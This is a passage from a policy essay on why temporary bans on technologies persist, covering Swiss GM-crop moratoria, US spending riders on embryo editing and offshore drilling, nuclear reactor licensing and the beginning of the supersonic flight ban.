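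The European Parliament approved looser rules for many edited plants on June 17, 2026. On the same day, scienceindustries' *Neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026) called on the Swiss government to rework its draft quickly and present a usable bill. The association said the draft would in effect make growing or importing the plants impossible, and that a broad majority in the consultation had wanted to move closer to the European approach. In September, the plant breeding professor Bruno Studer wrote in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that Switzerland had missed the opportunity the EU had taken.

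Opponents of the techniques are also dissatisfied. Swiss growers depend heavily on varieties bred in the EU, where many edited plants will now count as conventional and only the seed will carry a label. Ordinary tests often cannot identify an edited plant, so the moratorium may become difficult to enforce whatever parliament decides. Ueli Schmezer, a campaigner and member of parliament, wants the government to develop detection methods and check imports everywhere, according to Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*.

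Schmezer's association had also tried to take the matter back to the voters. Its popular initiative "For GMO-free food", launched in September 2024, demanded a risk assessment of every genetically engineered organism, labels on GM products, protection for GM-free farming and limits on patents. The campaign submitted it on February 27, 2026 (StopOGM, *Initiative « Pour des aliments sans OGM » déposée le 27 février 2026*, 2026), and claimed 137,000 supporters. But a recount found only about 96,200 of the 100,000 valid signatures it needed, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*. The organizers say at least 5,000 more certified signatures have gone missing, and they have filed a criminal complaint. As things stand, there will be no popular vote.

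### Inertia or choice

Defenders of the moratorium can reasonably reply to the charge of inertia that the Swiss keep choosing it. When the government consulted on the fourth extension, 80% of the 116 organizations and authorities that gave a view supported it and 11% opposed it. Supporters included all 25 cantons that replied, six of eight political parties, and most farming, retail and consumer groups. A democracy may reject a crop without proving to plant breeders that it is dangerous. Several research institutions in effect accepted this, taking no explicit position on the extension and pointing out that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

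The consultation figures count organizations that chose to reply, not a sample of citizens, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Respondents were also divided in ways the figures don't show. The canton of St. Gallen and the Green Liberal party wanted to keep the halt for older GM crops but exempt the new techniques, and about half of all respondents wanted the government to settle the open questions during the extra time. One vote on an expiry date could not record these views. The committee held no consultation on the fifth extension because, it said, the content was unchanged and everyone's position was already known. That was probably true, but skipping the consultation was odd when the deadline is meant to make people argue their case again.

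Legislators also faced little pressure to end the moratorium, because any economic losses were hard to see. The committee reported no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, but nobody can observe the harvests of crops that farmers were not allowed to plant. The United States and Canada did object to the fourth extension as protectionist.

Sunset clauses elsewhere have had different outcomes. Some of the local American moratoria in Bommarito's inventory lapsed. The US Congress let a ten-year ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, but it repeatedly renewed a temporary research tax credit created in 1981 and made it permanent in 2015. An expiry date seems to matter most when support is narrow or divided, because the law ends if legislators cannot agree to renew it. Where a comfortable majority likes the law, as in Switzerland, legislators have to vote again but can extend it without looking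 hard at the evidence.

The test for hardening gives different results for the two kinds of plant. The moratorium on transgenic crops has far outlasted its original term, but the extensions of 2013 and 2017 look like decisions on the merits rather than neglect, even if one thinks they were poor decisions. Parliament had the results of NRP 59, and later a concrete plan for allowing cultivation, and it preferred GM-free farming.

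The argument that the moratorium has hardened is stronger for gene-edited plants. Voters in 2005 could not have had CRISPR in mind, and the last two extensions were explicitly meant to give parliament more time to decide. Parliament could have let the halt on these plants lapse in 2025 without allowing them to be grown without approval, since the Gene Technology Act would still have required a license for each one.

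## Veto points and bans renewed each year in spending bills

Most Swiss legislators wanted the moratorium on GM crops each time they extended it. A ban can also survive when most legislators would rather loosen it, because changing a law usually requires several people or bodies to agree, and any of them can refuse. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) called them veto players. Some are institutions, such as a president or a second chamber, and others are political parties. In the United States, a change in federal law needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto.

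### Why a ban can outlast its majority

The simplest version of the theory places policies on a line. It assumes that each actor has one ideal point on the line, has full information, and tries to bring the law as close to that point as possible (Ganghof and Schulze, *Institutionen und Vetospieler*). A party that wants a tax rate of 50 percent when the current rate is 40 would therefore accept any new rate between 40 and 60.

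Suppose 0 on the line is a complete ban on some technology, 100 is no restriction, and the current law is at 40.

| Actor | Ideal point | New laws it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| House | 80 | Anything above 40 |
| Senate | 50 | Between 40 and 60 |
| President | 20 | Anything below 40 |

No change is acceptable to all three, so the law stays at 40. The House and Senate both want looser rules and would get them if two votes out of three were enough.

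The law is stuck because it lies between the lowest ideal point and the highest. It can be loosened only if the most restrictive actor comes to prefer a looser law than the current one. If new evidence moved the president's ideal point from 20 to 35, the law would stay the same, but if it moved that point to 45, all three actors would accept anything between 40 and 50.

Tsebelis's theory predicts that laws change least when veto players are numerous, far apart in their preferences and internally united. Such claims are often conditional, as an Independent Institute review of his later book notes. In the example, a fourth body with an ideal point of 60 would make no difference, because it would accept any change that the other three accepted.

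A rough calculation shows how much several veto points can delay a repeal. Suppose that a repeal needs the approval of a House committee, the full House, the Senate and the president, and that each approves with probability one half in a given session. If their decisions are independent, the repeal has a one in sixteen chance of passing each session (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). With one session a year, repeal takes sixteen years on average, and the ban has a slightly better than even chance of lasting more than ten.

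The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each decision is independent. When one party controls all four bodies, they tend to agree, and if they always agreed, the repeal would pass in half of all sessions. When rival parties split control, the chance may be lower than one in sixteen. The sessions aren't independent either, since a committee that refused last year has mostly the same members this year. The calculation therefore shows how veto points can prolong a ban, but it does not predict how long any real ban will last.

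One reluctant committee can be enough to block a change to a ban. California's AB 2647, for example, had its exemption replaced with a study before the bill cleared its first committee. Rules that require more than a simple majority, such as the European Union's rules for approving GM crops, also make change harder.

### How a rider works

A rider is hard to end even though it lapses with the spending bill that contains it. In principle, the House, the Senate or the president could each refuse to renew it, which should make it easier to end than an ordinary law. But each has to accept or reject the whole bill. If no spending bill passes, parts of the government shut down, and few legislators would risk that over one paragraph.

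Much of the text of spending bills also carries over from one year to the next, so a rider usually stays in unless someone notices it, proposes leaving it out and defends the omission.

Most riders leave an agency's legal powers in place but bar it from spending money to use them in the forbidden way. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) also use "rider" for 143 instructions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a House committee's report on its spending bill. Those instructions are not legally binding, though agencies generally follow them. The riders discussed here are in the bills themselves and are binding.

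When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending under the same conditions, so the riders continue too. Ending a rider can take careful drafting. In the fiscal 2026 agriculture and FDA spending law, Congress canceled an older provision by naming both the original section and the version that a stopgap had extended.

### The embryo-editing rider

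In December 2015, Congress added a rider to the FDA's budget to stop anyone from trying to produce a gene-edited baby. Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, proposed the language, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*. The institute, which opposes abortion, described the rider as the only new pro-life item in that year's omnibus spending bill.

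The rider covers research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification", meaning a change that the resulting person could pass on to children. Researchers need the FDA's clearance before testing a drug or biological product in people. Normally a trial may begin thirty days after the agency receives an application, unless the agency objects. A trial involving such embryos might therefore have gone ahead by default if the rider had only stopped officials from reviewing applications. The rider also forbids the FDA to acknowledge these applications and treats each one as never received, so the thirty days never start.

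The rider therefore works much like a ban, although it formally restricts only federal spending. *What Rider?*, published in Biopolitical Times by an advocacy group that supports the restriction, describes it as the closest thing the United States has to a policy against heritable editing. More than forty other countries ban the practice by statute.

The most serious attempt to remove the rider came in 2019. In May, a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee left it out of the following year's draft bill, as Science reported in *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019). A Chinese scientist had announced the first gene-edited babies months earlier, and supporters said the rider was needed to prevent similar experiments, according to Scientific American. On June 4, the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider by voice vote, on an amendment from Aderholt, as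 Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research in Ag* (2019).

That year, a change in the draft was enough to drop the rider, and its supporters had to win a vote to restore it, which they did easily. This doesn't quite fit the idea that riders survive because nobody has to act. Stein reports in *U.S. House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies* that Representative Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican, told the committee that nearly every nation accepted the prohibition "due to the unknown risks". Some scientists opposed the ban, but no large group in Congress was ready to fight to end it.

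Some of the support was reluctant, however. Several Democrats voted to restore the rider while asking for a study of mitochondrial replacement, according to BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019). The technique uses a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, to keep a mother from passing on certain diseases. It does not edit genes, but the change is heritable, so the rider stops it too. The committee could have written a narrower rider, but restoring the old wording was easier, and members who wanted to separate the two techniques got a request for a study.

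The rider is still in force as Section 734 of the fiscal 2026 law, enacted in November 2025. The House bill for fiscal 2027 repeats it word for word under the same section number. The House passed the bill on June 4, 2026, by 213 votes to 210, and the Senate received it four days later, according to LegiScan's *US HB8646* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text for the same agencies.

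In the meantime, a stopgap extended current spending through December 11, 2026. The House approved it by 370 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. Under the usual terms of a stopgap, the embryo rider continues too, though probably hardly any members considered it when they voted.

Even people who follow the FDA closely may not notice how old a rider is. In June 2026, Newberger and colleagues, who write for an FDA law blog, suggested that Section 734 might be a step toward tighter constraints. Congress had first enacted the restriction more than ten years earlier.

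The 2019 vote carries some weight under the test for hardening because the committee knew about the new technology and a recent misuse of it when it chose to keep the restriction. But it made that choice in a short meeting on a spending bill, without the study that some of its members wanted. The rider also has no condition that would end it, unlike the moratorium that Lander and colleagues proposed in 2019.

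### Dickey-Wicker and research on embryos

The Dickey-Wicker amendment, an older rider from 1996, bars the use of federal health research money to create human embryos for research. It also bars funding for studies in which embryos are destroyed, discarded or knowingly exposed to more risk than the rules allow for research on fetuses in the womb (Stith-Coleman 1998, *Human Embryo Research*). Unlike the embryo-editing rider, it does not restrict privately funded work.

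The embryo research ban survived an early challenge in much the same way as the later rider. In June 1996, supporters of the research were celebrating a setback for the ban when the full House committee voted to continue it, according to The Scientist. John Eppig, a scientist at Jackson Laboratory in Maine, doubted that any politician would win votes by promising to lift the ban, because the possible benefits of the research were "difficult to explain to the public".

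Administrations of both parties funded related work without repealing the rider. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell, but researchers destroy an embryo to obtain them. According to *Stem Cell Research* (Johnson and Williams 2005), President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on these cells for the first time in August 2001, but only on cell lines that already existed. This was compatible with the rider if the rider covered the destruction of an embryo but not later work on the cells.

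President Barack Obama removed Bush's limits in March 2009. Within days he signed an omnibus spending act that renewed Dickey-Wicker. *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*, in BNA Medical Research Law & Policy Report, warned that it was unclear whether the rider still prevented the funding Obama wanted to allow. A federal appeals court accepted the government's narrower reading of the rider in 2012.

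That reading may have helped keep the rider in place. Scientists could get federal money for much of the work they cared about, so they had less reason to press for repeal. The drawback is that the law's effect depends on an interpretation, and a later administration could change its funding policy without asking Congress.

Defenders of the amendment reasonably cite its long run of renewals as evidence of agreement, but that evidence is weaker than it sounds. Republican and Democratic Congresses and presidents have approved the amendment every year since 1996, as CBN's *This Key Barrier to Experimenting on America's Youngest Humans* emphasizes in urging Congress to keep it. But a president who signs a spending bill to fund hospitals and schools does not necessarily endorse every paragraph in it, and Obama's signature in 2009 is hard to read as a judgment on embryo research.

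Dickey-Wicker is also a doubtful example of a moratorium. Its sponsors objected to destroying embryos and to making taxpayers pay for it, and no experiment could settle either objection. The rider expires each year because Congress put it in a spending bill, so its age does not show that a temporary measure failed to end as planned.

### How the offshore drilling ban ended

Congress let one long-lived rider lapse. Starting in 1982, the rider denied the Department of the Interior money for oil and gas leasing on large parts of the Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed beyond state waters. The ban eventually covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Supporters argued that drilling posed unacceptable environmental risks and threatened coastal tourism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. President George H.W. Bush added an executive restriction in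 1990, so opening much of this area to drilling then required lifting both restrictions.

Critics first tried to win over opponents with a plan to let states opt out of the ban and give those that did a larger share of the royalties. A House committee approved the plan in October 2005, but it failed, and Congress kept renewing the rider.

Three years later the politics had changed. Crude oil prices had nearly doubled in a year and reached a record (Humphries, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*, August 2008). President George W. Bush lifted the executive restriction in July and pressed Congress to end its own. In September the House passed an energy bill that would have partially lifted the ban. Two weeks later the Senate voted 78 to 12 for a spending bill that let the ban expire (JURIST, *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling*,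 2008). The ban ended on September 30, 2008, after 26 years.

Gas prices, which voters saw as a cost of the ban, were high shortly before an election. Offshore drilling could have done little to lower them that year, since new fields take years to develop, but legislators still had to answer for the ban. The president, whose signature the spending bill needed, also opposed renewal. Supporters who insisted on the ban would therefore have risked a government shutdown, a risk that in an ordinary year falls on whoever wants a rider removed.

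One case cannot show which of these mattered most. High oil prices and a president opposed to the ban may both have been needed to end it. Embryo editing has had neither kind of pressure. Few families might benefit, and because the treatment does not exist, voters are not paying a visible price for it each week.

The drilling ban ended much as it had lasted, through a large spending bill and then by default. The bill the Senate voted on also funded disaster assistance and most of the government, so the 78 votes do not measure support for drilling. Once the rider was out, the ban would return only if Congress added it again. Oil prices collapsed within months, and in January 2009 Democrats, who had been the ban's main defenders, held both Congress and the White House, but they did not bring the annual ban back.

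Hagerty (2010) notes in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* that some areas stayed closed after the lapse for other reasons. A separate 2006 law, for instance, kept part of the Gulf of Mexico off limits until June 2022. Where no ban remained, the department still had to plan and hold a lease sale before any company could drill.

### Vetoes also block new bans

People who favor caution can reply that veto points prevent a legislature from dropping a safeguard because of a brief change in mood. In the drilling case, for example, a price spike that soon reversed helped end a ban that had lasted a generation. If the harm from lifting a restriction would be irreversible, a slow repeal may be worth the years of lost benefits.

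Veto points also make restrictions harder to adopt. If the law in the earlier example allowed the technology freely and one of the three actors wanted to keep it that way, the other two could not pass a ban. *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider*, from the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, lists dozens of proposed riders that Democrats kept out of a fiscal 2026 spending package, on subjects from abortion to gun violence research. The document is partisan, and most of the proposals had nothing to do with technology, but it shows that a rider can be hard to get into a spending bill.

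Veto points protect whatever law is already in place, so on their own they do not explain why restrictions in particular would accumulate. Posner and Vermeule make a similar objection to ratchet theories.

A scare could explain how such a restriction is enacted. Suppose the technology is unrestricted, at 100 on the line, when an accident moves the ideal points of the president, Senate and House to 20, 40 and 60. All three now prefer a law at 40 to no restriction, so they enact one. A few years later the alarm fades, and the ideal points drift to 20, 50 and 80, as in the first example. The Senate and House now want looser rules, but the president, still at 20, would block them, so the law stays at 40.

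Veto points can also keep a ban from returning once it is lifted. A shortage or a price spike can unite all three actors behind lifting a ban, and those who later regret it will need all three to agree to restore it. Veto points would produce more lasting bans than lasting permissions only if scares unite the three actors more often than shortages or price spikes do. That may be true of new technologies, since accidents are easy to see and few people miss a product they have never had.

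## The burden of proof and the stall in US reactor licensing

A licensing agency can stop a technology without legislators voting for a ban. Applicants must show that a project meets the rules before they can go ahead, so unresolved doubt has much the same effect as a refusal. Federal law never banned new reactors in the United States, but *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that none entered service between 1996 and 2016. One common explanation is that the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, demanded more proof than builders could afford to supply.

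### Who must prove what, and how strongly

A rule about proof has to settle who produces the evidence, how strong it must be and who loses if it is inconclusive. In NRC proceedings, the applicant normally has the burden under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010), a related rule for hearings on spent fuel storage, states explicitly that the applicant bears the "risk of non-persuasion", which means the applicant loses if the evidence leaves the question open. But anyone who wants a full trial-style hearing must first show that one should be held, so different parties can carry the burden on different questions.

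The required strength of proof matters as much as who must supply it. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a reactor design is safe. The design passes if the applicant has to show only that safety is more likely than not, but fails if the applicant has to show it with 95% confidence. It would pass if opponents had to show with 95% confidence that it was unsafe. Under the lenient standard, then, who bears the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced, while under the strict one it decides every case where the probability of safety is between 5% and 95%.

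In practice, the burden of proof can also shift to a reactor's opponents. In 1981 Congress was considering interim licenses that would let finished reactors run before any public hearing. *Regulatory Reform Arrives at the NRC* (1981), published in the Environmental Law Reporter, warned that the applicant would then carry the burden only "nominally", because opponents would find it very hard to justify an expensive change once a plant was producing power.

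### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle holds that people should guard against possible harms before science has confirmed them. Governments adopted a weak version at a 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The best argument for this version is that some harms can be proven only once the damage is done, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late. Principle 15 still lets governments weigh costs, and it does not assign the burden of proof.

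SEHN's 1998 *Wingspread Statement* went further, saying that whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment should bear the burden of proof. There is a good case for this too. A developer knows the product best, can pay for tests and keeps the profits, while other people bear much of the harm. If the public has to prove danger, a company gains by not looking for it.

However, the Wingspread statement sets no standard of proof, and it applies to any threat of harm, no matter how small. Refusing a technology can also hurt people, for example if a utility burns coal instead. The signers partly anticipated this objection by calling for a review of all the alternatives, including doing nothing. American reactor licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as the signers wanted, but it requires only "reasonable assurance" of safety rather than certainty.

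### What trials can show before a technology is in use

Some standards of proof are impossible to meet in advance, no matter who bears the burden. Suppose a device fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* such uses is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

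Three hundred trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

The United States has had roughly 100 reactors in operation, which add about 100 reactor-years of experience each year. That fleet would have to run for 300 years without a severe accident to show by experience alone that such accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A new design starts with no experience, so a regulator who insisted on this kind of evidence could never license it.

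Engineers avoid this problem by testing parts and calculating the risk of the whole. If an accident requires three independent safety systems to fail at once, and each fails less than once in 100 demands, the chance that all three fail together is below one in a million. About 900 tests can support that figure, instead of three million. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used much more elaborate versions of this calculation and concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small.

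The calculation fails if one event can disable several systems. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, according to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation. Critics also argued that Rasmussen's team had missed many routes to a major accident, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

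Two months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the reactor's core melted. Regulators had mostly prepared for a large pipe to break. Very little radiation escaped, but the NRC now had good reason to distrust reassuring calculations and no practical way to replace them with trials. It responded by adding requirements, including stricter operator training, more inspectors and better emergency plans.

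### A pause that ended and orders that did not return

The NRC was then four years old. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, partly because President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, and the NRC opened in January 1975.

After the accident, the NRC announced that it would issue no new reactor licenses until it had finished evaluating what happened. The agency could meet this condition itself, and it did. It let plants resume loading fuel and testing at low power in February 1980, issued a full-power license that August, and licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years.

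The House voted 254 to 135 against a six-month moratorium on construction permits (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Construction Moratorium*, 1979). In a December 1979 statement that the NRC later circulated, President Carter said the country did not have the luxury of a "lengthy moratorium".

During the pause, safety at existing reactors took priority over new licensing, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). This left a backlog of 11 nearly complete plants waiting for licenses in 1981, and delay could cost an owner half a million dollars a day. The Environmental Law Reporter attributed most of the delays to the NRC's staff, although many in Congress wanted to restrict the citizens' groups that contested licenses.

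But the pause ended once the reason for it had passed, though demand for new plants never recovered. The NRC received no applications for construction permits for decades after 1978, the year before the accident. The long stall therefore does not fit the definition of a de facto moratorium well, because the NRC could not withhold approvals that nobody had requested.

Licensing could still have caused the stall by discouraging utilities from applying. According to the NRC's own history, the complexity of the process seemed to be a major deterrent by the late 1980s. The owners of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating license by 1960. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and did not get an operating license until 1990. Seabrook cost about 23 times as much to build per unit of capacity, or roughly five times as much after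 adjusting for general inflation.

### A radiation rule with no fixed stopping point

Critics of the NRC often single out the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. Under this rule, an operator whose doses are already below the limit must reduce them further where that is practical.

An early form of the rule dates from 1971. Two scientists at a government laboratory had claimed that permitted doses could cause thousands of extra cancers a year. Most radiation experts thought the claim was greatly exaggerated, but the Atomic Energy Commission still proposed design objectives that would in effect cut permitted releases from plants by a factor of about 100.

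ALARA could absorb the savings from cheaper reactors, because their owners could afford more protection and regulators might then consider it reasonable. The word "reasonably" should prevent this by ruling out measures that cost far more than they are worth, but regulators have found it hard to declare any dose too small to matter. In 1990 the NRC proposed a policy allowing it to exempt materials that exposed people to no more than 1 millirem a year, a hundredth of the limit it was adopting for the public. Citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the agency shelved the plan. None of this shows how much ALARA added to the cost of building reactors, and the main cost studies do not isolate its effect.

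### Why construction stopped

The Three Mile Island accident cannot fully explain the stall in US reactor licensing. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that construction costs rose 190% among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onward and finished before the accident.

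Regulation was also tightening in these years, so this evidence does not rule it out as a cause. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures Pielke takes from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. Regulators often applied the changes to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

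*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the broadest cost comparison, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs rose much less in many other countries, and the authors concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

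Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that South Korea was the only country where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national utility and were unaudited. They agreed that the accident had raised American costs, partly through new requirements. Their main complaint was that overnight cost leaves out interest, which was very high in those years. The Environmental Law Reporter put rates at 15–20% in 1981.

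Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, which its owner borrows in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction.

| Interest rate | Total cost if built in 6 years | Total cost if built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.13 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 15% | $1.46 billion | $2.42 billion |

Doubling the construction time adds about $200 million to the cost at a 5% interest rate and almost $1 billion at 15%, although general inflation would have offset part of the larger figure. Regulatory delay and interest rates therefore each increased the other's effect, so no study can assign the whole loss to one of them.

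*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compared 107 American plants and found that costs rose even among plants of the same standard design. It then divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 1987.

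Regulation accounts for only part of the 72%. New safety rules created a lot of the extra engineering work, but some of it had other causes, and indirect costs also include payroll taxes and the relocation of supervisors. Workers surveyed at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which suggests poor management.

Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Regulation as a whole could account for a larger share, because safety rules also influenced designs and slowed work in less direct ways. Generalizing from this building is also risky, because its direct costs made up only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in the early part of the period.

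Results also varied widely under the same regulator. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the Lovering study, cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida. The plant was under construction when the accident happened, yet its builders completed it in six years at a relatively competitive cost, which suggests that regulation alone did not make reactors unaffordable.

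Slower growth in electricity demand gave utilities a reason to stop ordering reactors, regardless of what the NRC did. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use had grown about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years. Growth then fell to less than half that rate. A reactor took 10 to 15 years to plan, license and build, so utilities had plants on order to meet demand that would not materialize.

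Cheap natural gas made a nuclear revival much harder after 2008, but it cannot account for the cancellations in the 1970s. The Cato Institute calculated in 2022 that even if American construction costs fell to $4,000 per kilowatt, well under half the recent level, power from a new reactor would still cost more than power from a gas plant. Closing the gap would take a carbon tax of at least $70 a ton.

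The two reactors added to the Vogtle plant in Georgia are the best recent test of the licensing explanation. The NRC approved their construction and operation together in 2012, under a process meant to spare builders a second round of licensing. They still cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Pielke, citing the Department of Energy, attributes the overrun to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and a workforce that had lost its experience during 30 years without construction.

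A long moratorium can raise the cost of starting again, as skilled workers retire and suppliers close. The higher cost then discourages new projects even after the original obstacle is gone. The second new reactor at the Vogtle plant cost less than the first, which suggests that builders can recover some of the lost skill, but only by building more reactors.

Regulation seems to have contributed heavily to the stall, especially when new rules applied to half-built plants, but it was probably not the only cause. Some of the added cost also improved safety. The accident record examined in *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests that plants became safer once the industry lost its early political protection. Nobody has shown whether the safety gain justified the cost.

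### Faster decisions since 2024

Congress and the White House have since pressed the NRC to decide more quickly. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, lowered the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. It also told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. A May 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and told the NRC to reconsider ALARA.

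Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, goes back to a 2019 law. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to request exemptions or argue that a requirement did not apply. Under Part 53, which the NRC published in draft in October 2024, they can instead show that their design meets general safety goals. *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility* (gHale, 2026) links to news of an approved rule to streamline the licensing of reactor designs.

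Reviews have become much faster. The NRC reviewed NuScale's small-reactor design from 2017 to 2020, and the company said it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. On September 29, 2026, the NRC approved construction of a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review that finished four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). Part of the work was already done, because the Tennessee Valley Authority, which will build the reactor, had held an early permit for the site since 2019.

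On November 9 the NRC approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott, Texas, which will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical site. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports that this was the agency's third construction permit for an advanced reactor in 2026 and that the review met an 18-month schedule. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, called it proof that the agency could do rigorous reviews on predictable timelines. We cannot tell from the speed alone whether the older reviews wasted time or the new ones are less thorough.

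The reforms have not moved the burden of proof, and a deadline for a decision does not guarantee approval. Both projects will need separate operating licenses before they load fuel. By then their owners will have spent most of the money, and the NRC will be under heavy pressure to approve them. If the plants go over budget as badly as Vogtle did despite quick permits, slow licensing will be a much less convincing explanation for the decades without new reactors.

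## When a ban prevents the research needed to lift it: supersonic flight over land

A company that wants to license a reactor may find the required evidence expensive, but it is allowed to collect it. Some bans cause evidence starvation, which means they keep the evidence from being produced. Officials will lift the ban only if they see evidence that the technology is acceptable, and that evidence can come only from trials or ordinary use. The ban stops both, or leaves nobody with a reason to pay for them. The lack of evidence then becomes a reason to keep the ban, whether or not the technology is safe.

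A law can prevent the research needed to lift a ban by forbidding that research outright, but more often it forbids only the product. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops allowed field trials, and the state paid for the NRP 59 research program. The Dickey-Wicker amendment leaves embryo research legal but denies it federal funding.

Companies may decline to pay for research, even when it is legal, if the resulting product is banned. Suppose tests would cost $200 million and an open market would be worth $1 billion to the company. The tests are worth paying for only if there is more than a 20% chance that they succeed and officials then lift the ban. Few investors would assume odds that high for a rule that had stood for thirty years. Rivals could also use the results without paying for them, so each company has a reason to wait for another to run the tests.

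The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, in force since 1973, looks like a clear example of a ban that prevents the research needed to lift it. Regulators adopted it because they did not know how much noise people would accept, and they still don't know.

### What a sonic boom is

When an aircraft flies faster than sound, the air cannot move aside fast enough and piles up in shock waves, which are sudden jumps in pressure. The nose, wings and engines each produce shock waves, which usually merge into two on the way down, one from the front of the aircraft and one from the rear. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder, often a double one.

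An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it passes the speed of sound. The boom is heard along a strip of ground known as the boom carpet, which is roughly a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, according to *Quieting the Boom*, a history published by NASA (Benson, 2013). An airliner crossing 2,500 miles of the United States at 60,000 feet would expose about 150,000 square miles to its boom. That is a twentieth of the area of the 48 contiguous states and, at average population density, would be home to about 16 million people.

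Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, and the boom from a large aircraft at high altitude adds only one or two. People notice such a small change because it happens within a few thousandths of a second.

### Six months of booms over Oklahoma City

In June 1963 President Kennedy approved development of an American supersonic airliner. The Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967, needed to know whether people would put up with the noise. An earlier series of flights over St. Louis had annoyed about 35% of the residents interviewed.

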